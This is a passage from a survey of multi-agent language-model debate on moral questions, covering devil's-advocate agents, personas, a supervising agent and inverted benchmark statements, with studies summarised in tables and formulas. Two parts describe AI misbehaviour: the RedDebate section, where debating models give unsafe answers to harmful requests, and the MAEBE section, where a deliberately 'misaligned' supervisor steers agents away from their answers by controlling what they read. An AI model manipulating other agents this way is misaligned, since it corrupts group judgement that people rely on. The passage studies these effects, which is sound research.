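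A mixed group may still be worth having because it can bring out considerations that two agents with the same instruction would miss, such as the number of people the patient might infect or the trust that other patients place in their doctors. This benefits the discussion even if the final verdict is no stricter.

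## An agent told to disagree: the devil's advocate

A devil's advocate has to argue against the prevailing view, whereas an agent told to reason from duties or outcomes can still reach its own verdict. Designers use the role when they worry that a group will agree too quickly. Most of the evidence about it comes from exam questions and requests for dangerous help, and only a little from moral dilemmas.

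### Four choices in building the role

A designer has to decide whom the devil's advocate opposes, whether it may concede, whether its rating counts, and who gives the final verdict. Each choice can change the result even if no agent persuades another.

In the case of the doctor who wants to warn a patient's wife, suppose that A would rate disclosure at 5, B at 3 and C at 5, and that the discussion doesn't change their views. The designer makes C the devil's advocate and tells it to give a rating that matches the side it argues, either 1 if it argues against disclosure or 7 if it argues for it.

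| C's role | Ratings that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 5 | Acceptable, by two to one; average 4.3 |
| Opposes A, never concedes, votes | 5, 3, 1 | Unacceptable, by two to one; average 3.0 |
| Opposes B, never concedes, votes | 5, 3, 7 | Acceptable, by two to one; average 5.0 |
| Opposes A, but gives its own view at the end | 5, 3, 5 | Acceptable, by two to one; average 4.3 |
| Opposes A, does not vote | 5, 3 | Tie; average 4.0 |
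| Opposes A, and A alone decides | 5 | Acceptable |

The group rejects disclosure if C opposes A, but if C opposes B, the group accepts disclosure more strongly than it would without a devil's advocate. Telling C to oppose the majority would give it nothing to oppose, because A and B disagree. If C is never allowed to concede, a group that needs unanimity can't reach a verdict even when A and B agree.

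The designer could also have a separate judge read the transcript and decide. The judge would see one agent arguing for disclosure and two against, although two of the three would accept disclosure if they spoke for themselves. The ruling may then depend on whether the judge knows that C was told to disagree.

When a devil's advocate gives the rating *d* instead of its own rating *s*, the average in a group of *n* agents changes by (*d* − *s*) / *n*. Here the change is (1 − 5) / 3, or −1.3 points. In a group of nine, the same agent would lower the average by only 0.4 points. The average shifts by this amount even if the devil's advocate persuades no one. Persuasion would show only in the ratings of A and B.

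The devil's advocate also has no fixed moral direction. It argues against the group's view, whether the group approves or disapproves of a sacrifice. Suppose it moves the other agents' ratings half a point towards the opposite side in every dilemma. If the group starts out approving in half of the dilemmas, the average change is zero, even though every rating moved. Researchers therefore have to score each change by whether it goes against the group's first view.

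### Disagreement on questions with known answers

On questions with a correct answer, researchers can count the mistakes that forced disagreement causes. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several ways of making language models debate multiple-choice questions. In one method, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2023, an "angel" answers the question, and a "devil" gets a prompt that begins "You disagree with my answer" and asks for an answer and reasons. After each round, a third agent, the judge, either picks an answer or lets the debate continue.

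The final answer in the angel-and-devil debates was less accurate than the angel's first answer, averaged over all the datasets, while two other debate methods improved on the first answer. Smit and colleagues attribute the drop to the devil contradicting the angel even when the angel is right. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first answer. Let *p* be the probability that the angel is right and *m* the number of options. Assume that the devil picks one of the other options at random, and that the judge sides with the devil with probability *q*, whoever is right. The final answer is then correct with probability

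*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) / (*m* − 1)

On MedQA, a set of four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam, a single GPT-3.5 agent was right about 60% of the time. If the judge sided with the devil in 30% of debates (an invented figure), regardless of which side was right, accuracy would fall to 46%. The researchers also used 50 arithmetic puzzles, each with two options and a tempting wrong answer. The single agent was right on about half of these, so the same judge would leave accuracy at 50%. A judge that could sometimes recognise the better argument would do better on both sets.

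Smit and colleagues then softened the devil's advocate by adding the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varying X from 0 to 100. An agent that gives one answer to one question can't follow this literally, but higher values produced more agreement in the first round. Accuracy rose with agreement on two sets of medical questions but fell on the arithmetic puzzles, probably because the tempting first answer to the puzzles was so often wrong.

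On 376 medical exam questions, adjusting X improved the angel-and-devil method by about 15% and a method in which equal agents exchange answers by about 5%. It hardly affected a third method. Setting X to 90, which told the devil to agree nearly all the time, moved the angel-and-devil method from worst to best on MedQA. The researchers had chosen this value using questions that belong to MedQA, so the full-set result is not a fully independent check. The same value worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B.

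Moral dilemmas have no agreed value of *p*, so a researcher can count how often a devil's advocate changes a moral verdict but cannot tell how many of those changes are corrections.

### Rejecting safe and unsafe answers alike

Requests for dangerous help lie between exam questions and moral dilemmas. They usually have a right response, which is to refuse or answer harmlessly, but a model has to recognise the harm first. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had groups of models discuss such requests for three rounds.

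In the plain version, three models with identical roles debate under a synchronous protocol. In the version with a devil, one model answers, the devil rejects the answer whether or not it is safe, and an angel endorses it. The researchers tested every arrangement of the three models in these roles and averaged the results. A third version adds a "Socratic" agent, which asks the others for evidence and clarification instead of taking a side. The classifier LlamaGuard labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

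The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

| Models | Each alone, one answer | Peers only | Devil and angel | Socratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Llama, Phi | 38.7 | 28.8 | 24.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemma, Qwen, R1 | 44.4 | 34.7 | 36.4 | 28.9 |
| Grok-3-mini, R1, GPT-OSS | 30.4 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.7 |

Compared with peers only, the devil and angel reduced unsafe answers by 3.9 points in one trio and increased them by 1.7 and 2.9 points in the other two. The share of unsafe answers from R1, a small version of a DeepSeek model, rose in both of its trios, from 40.1% to 43.9% in one and from 37.0% to 44.2% in the other. On a second set of requests, where the harm is less direct, the devil and angel changed the totals by at most 0.6 points. The tables give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be chance.

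The instruction to reject everything helps to explain the mixed record, because a devil can push a model away from refusing to explain how to build a weapon as well as away from explaining it. In the first trio, the devil and angel lowered the total number of unsafe answers, even though they changed more answers from safe to unsafe than either of the other kinds of debate did. The total fell because even more answers changed from unsafe to safe or stayed safe.

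The comparison doesn't isolate the devil's effect, because the devil and the angel replaced ordinary peers together. The 17.7-point reduction that Asad and colleagues highlight is for the version with the Socratic agent, measured against models answering alone. That version had the lowest total in every trio, which suggests that an agent that asks questions may be more useful than one that always objects. However, the Socratic agent was an additional participant and ran on a different model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also tested three much larger models, but only as peers, so these results are weak evidence of how a devil would affect stronger systems.

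### An opponent who may not give way

An older experiment did use moral questions, though with two agents instead of a group. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, compiled 472 scenarios in Chinese, each with two options. In one, a lawyer finds evidence of a client's guilt and must decide whether to disclose it. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Ernie Bot and ChatGLM2, which newer models have since replaced.

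The tested model first chose an option and rated its own firmness from 1 to 3. An opponent running on another model then had to defend the option the tested model had rejected. The opponent's prompt set its firmness at 3 and instructed it to hold its position. After two rounds, the tested model was told to step out of the debate and choose again. The opponent had no vote in this final choice.

| Model | Changed a choice of firmness 3 after the debate | Expected changes if asked again without a debate (all choices) |
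|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 47% | 29% |
| Ernie Bot | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 7% |

The last column shows the chance that a model gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. It is calculated from another test, in which Liu and colleagues asked each model to make each choice three times without debate. ChatGLM2 picked the same option all three times in 56% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 89%. With two options and independent answers, the chance that two answers differ is two-thirds of the chance that three are not all the same, which gives 29% for ChatGLM2 and 7% for GPT-3.5.

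An opponent hardly ever changed the firm choices of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. ChatGLM2 changed its choices more often than repeating the questions alone would predict, so the opponent may have had some effect. This comparison is rough because the debate figures cover only the firmest choices, while the figures for repeated questions cover all of them.

ChatGLM2 gave 43% of its choices the lowest firmness score, and it abandoned 71% of those after a debate. The other three models used the lowest score so rarely that their results for it mean little. Liu and colleagues don't report how often models abandoned choices with the middle score, which Ernie Bot used 97% of the time.

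The prompts may also have made the models less likely to change their answers. The tested model was told not to change its position during the debate, so by the final question it had already written a rebuttal defending its first choice. Another weakness is that the option a model picks may not match its reasons. In the published debate about the lawyer, ChatGLM2 first chose to withhold the evidence but gave reasons for disclosing it. Afterwards it chose disclosure but gave reasons for withholding the evidence. Its view and its label both changed in this case, but a model that confuses the labels could also change one without the other.

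### One opponent or three

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, a more recent study, Wang and Koch (2026) placed the tested agent in a group of four. The agent first judged a moral dilemma on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). Three more instances of the same model then argued for positions the researchers had assigned them, and the tested agent judged the dilemma again. The study used 78 dilemmas and seven models, which ranged from mid-2024 releases to ones that were current at the time.

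Wang and Koch measured the change in the probability that the first agent gave to its original answer. The closest they came to adding a devil's advocate was replacing one of three supporters with an opponent. In Phi-4, a small model, the probability rose by 0.25 with three supporters and by 0.18 with two supporters and one opponent. It also rose in the five models that Wang and Koch class as more capable, so in at least six of the seven models the first agent became more certain of its answer despite the opponent.

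Larger opposition had different effects on different models.

| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |

Phi-4 lost confidence as the number of opponents grew. The other three models in the table were more confident with two opponents and one supporter than with three supporters. If one devil's advocate has little effect, adding a second could therefore strengthen the original verdict, as long as one agent still defends it.

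The distance between the opposing position and the agent's own also matters. In a separate test, Wang and Koch gave models a single argument for a different rating. The model's average judgement moved 30% to 50% of the way towards that rating when it was at most two points from the model's own, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. If an agent starts at 2, an argument for 4 would shift it by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and an argument for 7 by roughly 0.4 to 1.2. A devil's advocate that takes the most extreme position therefore has no clear advantage over a moderate one.

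These figures describe one agent's judgement, not a group's verdict. The supporters also had assigned positions, so the experiment has no ordinary group for comparison.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists distinguish sincere dissent from the assigned dissent of a devil's advocate, who may not believe what they argue. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a paper on this contrast, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), and another on genuine and contrived dissent as remedies for biased information seeking. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) briefly reviews earlier research and reports that people in the role can struggle to defend points they don't believe, and that their arguments become superficial or less persuasive. The review gives no effect sizes and covers the quality of arguments,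 not moral verdicts.

The same review suggests that AI agents could play devil's advocate in human teams. It cites Chiang and colleagues, who added a language-model devil's advocate to teams making risk predictions and found that it could improve their decisions under the right conditions. Those teams were made up of people, who may respond to a model's objections differently than other models would.

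Whether a prompted model can dissent sincerely depends on what "sincerely" means for a program, but a usable definition doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. An agent's dissent could count as sincere if the agent argues for the verdict it gives when asked alone, and as assigned if it argues that way only because of its role. In the example of the patient's wife, B opposes disclosure without any special instruction, while C opposes it only as devil's advocate.

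On this definition, assigned dissent could be weaker in models for the same reason as in people. A model trained to avoid harmful content may argue badly for a harmful act, or decline to argue for it at all. In the debates that Asad and colleagues ran, GPT-OSS answered openly harmful requests with brief refusals and almost never engaged with the other agents. Such a model might refuse the role if a designer told it to oppose a group that had rejected poisoning a patient. Other models may argue equally fluently for either side, in which case their assigned dissent would not be weaker for this reason.

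Whether the other agents are told about the role could also matter. If the transcript identifies C as the devil's advocate, A and B can discount its objections, just as people might. Wang and Koch found that the stated source of a view can change its influence considerably. When a prompt presented a position as GPT-4o's own earlier answer, GPT-4o adopted it in 91% of trials, compared with 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. In five other models, the gap was between 5 and 27 percentage points. Wang and Koch did not test the label "devil's advocate". A test would keep C's messages the same and vary only whether the other agents are told its role.

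### No direct test on moral dilemmas

The devil's advocate is the best-known role for a dissenting agent, but no known experiment compares how the same group of language models judges moral dilemmas with and without one. The literature is growing quickly, so such a study may exist.

The groups without roles that Keshmirian and colleagues studied would be a suitable baseline. The devil's advocate would need a different prompt from the other agents, since it can't both oppose the prevailing view and work towards a shared judgement.

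The role might even increase the utilitarian boost. The models usually start out disapproving of the harm in personal dilemmas, so a devil's advocate would have to argue for it.

In the printed discussion of the parent who must hand over one of two children, the agents moved from disapproval to approval. A devil's advocate told to oppose their opening view would have argued for choosing a child throughout. One told to oppose their current view would also have started by arguing for the choice, but would have switched to arguing against it once the ratings passed the midpoint, perhaps after its own arguments had helped push them there. A designer who wants the group to remain strict has more reason to tell an agent to oppose the harm from the start than to use a devil's advocate. That agent would be a rule-follower, and it would hold its position even if the other agents came to share it.

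## Giving agents a background and personality, and whether they keep it

A rule-follower or a devil's advocate gets its side of the argument from its prompt, but a persona only describes a person, and the model has to work out what such a person would think. In the example of the patient's wife, Agent B's prompt describes a religious, cautious 58-year-old nurse from Portugal but doesn't mention confidentiality. A designer who expects this nurse to oppose disclosure is relying on the model's assumptions about such nurses, which may be stereotypes and may change with a newer model.

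### Five hundred personas judge 131 quarrels

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on personas in moral debates. (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, who compiled the Chinese scenarios, are a different team.) They took their cases from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They kept 131 relationship stories that had split human annotators evenly, with more than five votes for each side, and had GPT-4o shorten each to about 200 words. Nobody is sacrificed in these stories, so the results have no bearing on the utilitarian boost.

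Each persona combined six traits: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Ideology was either left or right, and either libertarian or authoritarian. Personality followed the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each persona was high or low in one of these and neutral in the other four. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from the 10,800 possible combinations.

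Four models, all since replaced, then rated who was to blame, from 1 (strongly the author of the story) to 5 (strongly the others).

| Model | Average rating without a persona | Traits with a statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | Age, gender, country, ideology, personality |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.63 | Age, ideology, personality |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.61 | Age, ideology, personality |
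| Qwen3-235B | 3.15 | Age, ideology, personality |

Ideology and personality made the most difference. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Open and agreeable personas were milder than average, and conscientious ones were more severe. Age had a smaller effect, with older personas slightly harsher. Social class had no significant effect on any model's ratings.

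In GPT-4o, personas changed the degree of blame but not its direction. Every persona group had an average below 2.86, the model's rating without a persona, so all of them leaned further towards blaming the author. In Llama 4, personas raised the averages above the no-persona rating of 2.61, though they stayed below 3. Adding a persona therefore shifted the two models in opposite directions, whatever its traits.

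Unlike the other three models, Qwen3 tended to blame the other people in the story. How personas affected this is unclear. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that Qwen3 more often shifts blame to others, but in the caption to its chart they give all the averages as below 3, which would mean it blamed the story's author. If the caption is right about the persona groups, personas made Qwen3 tend to blame the author instead. If the caption's wording was copied by mistake from the other models' charts, they probably didn't.

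A statistically significant effect in this experiment can also be small. If all 500 personas judged all 131 stories, each model gave 65,500 ratings, enough for a difference of a few hundredths of a point to be significant. The evenly split human votes are also an imprecise standard for bias, because annotators would average 3 whether they disagreed sharply about a story or all found both sides equally at fault. A model that always answers 2 is therefore not necessarily more biased than the annotators were.

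### What the persona prompts asked for

Some of the personality effect was written into the prompts. The description of high openness included the words "your views are liberal", and the one for low openness described someone who tends to be conservative, so part of the effect of openness may be an effect of ideology. The descriptions of agreeableness were moral instructions as much as personality traits. They told agents with low agreeableness that they were "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness" and agents with high agreeableness that they were a moral compass.

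The prompt also told the agents to reflect every aspect of their identity in their judgement and to make a decision consistent with who they were. A persona without these instructions might have less influence. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results resemble findings about real people, such as harsher judgements by older adults. That resemblance could come from the models' training text, which contains both the research and the stereotypes, so it doesn't show that a persona represents the views of the group it names.

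Other work suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the choice of persona. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about moral values while they played different characters. They measured how much the answers varied between characters and how consistent they were when a model played the same character repeatedly. Model family explained most of the differences in consistency, so a persona that gives consistent answers in one family may not in another.

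### Who gives way in a debate

For the debates, Liu and colleagues drew ten pairs of personas per story that had judged it differently. The two agents took turns for up to five rounds and gave a new rating after every turn. The prompt allowed them to update or keep their rating and included the words "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". The debate ended early if their ratings converged.

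The *consensus rate* is the share of debates that end with identical ratings. The *self-alignment rate* is the share of those agreements in which an agent's final rating matches its first. If agent A starts at 2, agent B starts at 4 and both end at 2, only A is self-aligned. If both end at 3, neither is.

Libertarian personas reached consensus more often than authoritarian ones, and libertarian-left personas were also especially self-aligned. Personas high in openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness also reached consensus more often, but those low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion kept their first rating most often.

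A high consensus rate is therefore poor evidence of persuasive skill, although Liu and colleagues sometimes treat it as such. An agent that gives in at once will always reach consensus. The self-alignment rate comes closer to measuring who persuaded whom, but it leaves out debates that end in disagreement, where both agents were stubborn.

The agents also became more certain as they talked. The model gave its chosen rating an average probability of about 75% at the start and about 99% by the end, whether or not the agent had changed its mind. According to the paper's text, libertarian-left personas were the most confident, but in its table they start at about 74%, compared with 80% for authoritarian-right personas, and both end at 99%. By the last turn, the agent can see its own earlier ratings, so the rise may reflect inertia rather than better arguments.

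Speaking order had no detectable effect on how often GPT-4o and Llama 4 agents agreed (*p* = 0.61 and 0.70), but that test didn't measure which of the two agents gave way. In a separate experiment with debates before a judge, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a significant advantage for the second speaker when the debaters took turns. It also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. A persona that moves an agent far from the model's usual view may therefore make the agent less persuasive.

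### A milder agent and a harsher verdict

A persona can change both an agent's initial judgement and whether it yields to the other agents, and these two effects can push the group's verdict in opposite directions.

Suppose a woman stays away from her brother's wedding because of an old quarrel, and asks whether she was wrong. Two agents, A and B, have to agree on a rating, where a higher number puts more of the blame on her family. The designer wants them to be less severe on her. Without personas, A starts at 2 and B starts at 1. The designer gives only A a highly agreeable persona, and A now starts at 4. These ratings are invented.

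| A's persona changes | A starts at | Who gives way | Joint rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no persona) | 2 | B | 2 |
| Only A's starting point | 4 | B | 4 |
| Only who gives way | 2 | A | 1 |
| Both | 4 | A | 1 |

In the pair, the agreeable agent gives in to its stern partner, and the joint verdict is one point harsher than without the persona. A designer who tested the persona on A alone would see a rise of two points and conclude that it worked. Both effects are plausible, since agreeable personas in the experiment blamed the author less and disagreeable ones held on to their ratings more.

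The same reasoning works for partial concessions. Let *a* be A's starting rating, *b* be B's, and *w* the weight of A's view in the outcome, from 0 if A gives way completely to 1 if B does. The joint rating is then *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. If the persona changes *a*₀ to *a*₁ and *w*₀ to *w*₁, the joint rating changes by

*w*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*a*₁ − *b*)

The term before the plus sign (+2 in the example) is the effect of the new starting point, and the term after it (−3) is the effect of conceding more or less. The second effect grows with the distance between the agents, so a persona that takes an extreme position but concedes easily can harm the designer's aim more than a moderate one. The formula assumes that the joint rating falls between the two starting points, which isn't always true of discussions between copies of one model.

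The published measures can't show which effect is stronger. They record how often pairs agreed and who kept a rating, but not whether the joint verdicts became harsher or more lenient towards the author. The comparison without personas covers only agents judging alone, so even this large experiment doesn't show whether a persona changes the verdict a pair would otherwise reach.

### Changing one's mind without changing character

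An agent can change its judgement and still keep its persona. Agent B, a cautious Portuguese nurse, can lower its rating of disclosure from 5 to 3 because another agent makes a good argument about the patient's trust, and still be in role. The persona has failed if B starts a message with "As a surgeon from Brazil", even if its rating stays at 5.

The rhetoric scores from the persona debates give some evidence on this. A language model rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its appeals to credibility, emotion and logic. The table shows how far apart the scores of contrasting personas were in the first and last turns.

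| Personas compared | Type of appeal | Gap in first turn | Gap in last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-left minus libertarian-right | Emotion | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| High minus low neuroticism | Emotion | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| High minus low conscientiousness | Credibility | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| High minus low agreeableness | Credibility | 0.98 | 1.46 |

The gaps between personas mostly widened during the debates, so the agents kept at least the style of their personas. If the personas had worn off, the gaps should have narrowed. However, some of these debates were very short because they ended as soon as the agents agreed. Other contrasts were slight from the start. Liu and colleagues describe authoritarian personas as relying more on credibility, but the first-turn averages were 2.61 and 2.64 for authoritarian personas, compared with 2.52 and 2.58 for libertarian ones.

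### National identities in groups of five

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) found much less stable personas in an older experiment, reported in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*. They gave agents nationalities and asked them contentious survey questions about international relations, though these were not moral dilemmas. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figures don't describe current models.

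Each agent first answered the question in private. The researchers excluded agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their assigned country, so every remaining agent began in character. Groups of five then discussed the question, with a manager choosing who spoke next, and each agent answered again in private. The researchers told some groups to collaborate and told others to debate, stand firm in their beliefs and keep their personas.

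| | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in which an agent claimed another nationality | 3.12% | 0.26% |
| Final opinions that no agent had stated before | 15.59% | 8.85% |

Agents told to stand firm lost their assigned identities more often and gave more opinions with no apparent source. An agent usually took on another nationality directly after someone had mentioned it, and often no member of the group had that nationality. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the latest messages influenced the model more than its role did.

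They counted lost identities by searching for phrases such as "As an X agent" with the wrong nationality. Agents in a debate may announce their nationality more often than agents who collaborate, which would give them more chances to get it wrong. The search also misses agents that argue like citizens of another country without naming it. The count of opinions from nowhere doesn't depend on this phrase, and those opinions were also more common after debates, by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 12 for lost identities.

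The agent that opened a discussion often dropped its private opinion before anyone else had spoken, apparently because its prompt named the other agents' nationalities. This happened less often in debates than in collaborations, so a debate prompt may protect an agent's opinion in its opening message but still make its identity less secure later. A persona can therefore also influence agents that don't have it. If the other members know that B is a religious nurse, they may adjust their views to suit B before B has written anything.

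In the debates, 53% of agents that began as the only dissenter in a group of five gave a different private answer at the end. So did 46% of agents in the four-agent majorities, and 29% of agents in groups that agreed unanimously at the start. There was no control in which agents answered twice without discussion, so much of this could be the model's ordinary variation from one run to the next rather than conformity.

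### Keeping philosophers in character

More recent work tries to fix the problem by adding software around the model. In *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) built debates for teaching ethics between agents that play philosophers such as Kant and Mill. Each agent has a store of its philosopher's beliefs and values, some of which it may not give up. Before the agent replies, the program retrieves relevant passages and discards any that conflict with those commitments. The Kant agent, for example, can't use material that reduces morality to calculation.

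To test this, the researchers interrupted trolley debates with a provocation in the fourth of ten turns. In one provocation, the five people on the track turn out to be murderers and the person on the other track is a scientist who can cure cancer. Agents applied their philosopher's framework in 51% of turns with ordinary retrieval and in 90% with the store of beliefs, a rise of 39 percentage points (reported as 39%).

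A turn counted as correct if it contained at least two keywords from the framework, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. An agent could use both terms and still conclude that one person should die to save five. The measure therefore shows that agents kept the vocabulary of their role, which is useful for students, but not that they kept its verdict. The test also included only eight debates, one for each of four versions of the system under each of two provocations.

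Masłowski and Chudziak also compared teams from opposed schools with teams from similar ones. When Aristotle and Aquinas debated Mill and Bentham, they stayed on topic in every turn after the provocation. When Aristotle and Plato debated Aquinas and Augustine, nearly all of the later turns were off topic, and the agents often drifted into faith and reason. The comparison covers six debates and again relies on keywords. It suggests that the choice of opponent may affect how well an agent keeps to its subject, but the two sets of debates also involved different philosophers.

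A larger follow-up, *Decoupling Thought from Speech* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026), placed three agents with conflicting doctrines in simulated emergencies, including a blackout and a biological containment crisis. One agent had to maximise the survival of the core of the system, another refused to sacrifice some people as a means of helping others, and the third put order first. Each agent had a private planning step before it spoke, in which it predicted its opponents' strongest reply, looked up its doctrine and wrote a short strategy. The program placed this strategy at the end of the prompt, because models tend to follow the most recent text.

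Across 270 debates, the average quality of the arguments rose from 0.694 to 0.822 with the full method. Planning without the doctrine made no significant difference. The scores are only indirect evidence that agents stayed in role, because they measure how clear, convincing and relevant an argument is, and an agent could argue well for a doctrine that was not its own. A language model also assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated with human ones at only *r* = 0.376 on a separate set of arguments.

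Both systems remind the agent of its role while it speaks, rather than only describing it at the start. A designer could easily do the same by repeating the persona at the end of each prompt, though neither study tested that alone. Reminders can also make agents too hard to persuade. If agents are never allowed to give up their core beliefs, the group may stay in character but never reach a verdict.

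### The cost of an irrelevant persona

A persona can also affect how an agent does unrelated tasks. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave single agents one of 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. The agents then did five kinds of practical task, such as planning housework, shopping online and querying a database.

DeepSeek V3 scored 71.2 in a card game without a persona and 45.0 when told that it was a person from Africa. This is the largest drop the researchers highlight. They report it as 26.2%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the model lost more than a third of its score. The table gives the card-game results for the six personas based on race or origin.

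| Model | No persona | Lowest with a persona | Highest with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 59.1 (from America) | 70.9 (Black) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.2 | 45.0 (from Africa) | 77.0 (White) |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 37.9 (White) | 57.9 (Asian) |

The same persona could help one model and harm another. The "White" persona gave DeepSeek V3 its best score in this set and Qwen3 its worst. On the other tasks, the changes were mostly smaller, and some were improvements. DeepSeek V3 completed 86% of household tasks without a persona and 92% with a Black or Asian one. Scores for operating a computer and querying a database usually changed by about five points or less.

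Some of the loss may come from how Cao and colleagues assigned the personas. Before the task, they added a short exchange in which a user announced the role and the model agreed and invited a question, but they left this out of the version without a persona. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, all six personas lowered the card-game score, as one would expect if the exchange itself distracted the model. The exchange can't explain the large differences between personas, because they all had the same one. The researchers report no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller differences would repeat.

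These results matter to a designer whose agents have to establish facts before they judge, although the tasks were not moral ones and involved no discussion between agents. In the case of the patient who plans to infect others, a persona meant to make an agent more cautious could also make it worse at working out how many people are at risk, and the group would then base its debate on the wrong number. A designer could try to prevent this by giving personas only to the agents that argue and leaving the fact-finding to an agent without one, though Cao and colleagues did not test this.

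## A supervising agent, and questions worded in opposite ways

A supervisor can control what the other agents read, while an agent with a persona is one speaker among several. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) put a supervisor in charge of groups that rated moral statements. They also rewrote each statement to make the opposite claim, which showed how much the ratings depended on the wording.

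### Six models and a go-between

The statements came from the Greatest Good Benchmark, which Marraffini and colleagues adapted from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Forty concern instrumental harm and 50 concern impartial beneficence. Agents rated their agreement from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more utilitarian answers.

The six models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, all since replaced.

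| Arrangement | Agents | What each agent could read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One | The statement |
| Round-robin, identical | Six copies of one model | All earlier messages |
| Round-robin, mixed | One from each model | All earlier messages |
| Star | One from each model, plus a supervisor | Its own exchange with the supervisor |

Each group discussed a statement for four rounds, and the researchers recorded the average of the agents' final ratings as the group's answer. They ran every statement 12 times with new agents in a random order. Most runs ended with all agents giving the same rating, but the researchers had chosen their system prompt partly because it produced such agreement, so other prompts might produce less.

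The solo models had the same system prompt as the agents in groups, so they were also told they belonged to a group. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the first agent to speak in a round-robin group, so any later difference probably came from the discussion.

The supervisor ran on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen and spoke to the agents one at a time. It was prompted to give each agent a truthful summary of the others' responses and to try to bring them all to a single answer, without being told which one. A second version, which Erisken and colleagues call misaligned, let each agent answer once and then tried to change that answer, acting as a devil's advocate that also controlled the flow of information. It succeeded if all the agents ended far from their first answers but still agreed with each other. Neither version was given a moral direction to aim for, so the experiment can't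 show whether a supervisor can steer a group towards a chosen verdict.

### Inverting the statement and the scale

One statement in the benchmark is that it is morally correct to cause people extreme pain in an experiment if this guarantees a painkiller that will save millions from suffering. The inverted version is that it is morally correct to let the millions suffer rather than cause that pain. In what they call double inversion, Erisken and colleagues inverted the statement and also reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 "strongly disagree". An agent that rejects the inverted statement therefore gives a high number, just as it would if it accepted the original statement on the original scale.

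The method can expose an agent that tends to agree with whatever it reads. Let *t* be the rating that matches the agent's view, and *a* the number of points by which it leans towards agreement. As long as the results stay between 1 and 7, its ratings are

original: *t* + *a*  inverted: *t* − *a*

The agents in this table are invented, and all three hold the same mildly anti-utilitarian view.

| Agent | *t* | *a* | Original | Inverted | Average |
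|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tends to agree | 3 | +2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tends to disagree | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

An agent that tends to agree seems utilitarian on the original statement and strongly anti-utilitarian on the inverted one. The average of the two ratings recovers its view, and half the difference between them gives its tendency to agree. Double inversion doesn't detect an agent that tends to pick high numbers, because 7 is the utilitarian answer in both versions.

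On the original statements, most models judging alone gave low ratings for harm and high ones for beneficence, as Marraffini and colleagues had found. On the inverted statements, most models' harm ratings changed a great deal, and some crossed the neutral midpoint. Those ratings had started low, so crossing the midpoint means they rose, and the models that gave them resemble the third agent in the table, not the second. They disagreed with both causing the harm and allowing it. Llama was an exception, because its beneficence ratings changed and its harm ratings hardly did.

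Erisken and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content makes models react most strongly to the first harm in a sentence, which differs between versions. They did not test this. Alternatively, a model may have overlooked the reversed scale and written 6 to mean "agree". The researchers think the models probably understood the statements, because the reasons the models gave followed the inverted logic.

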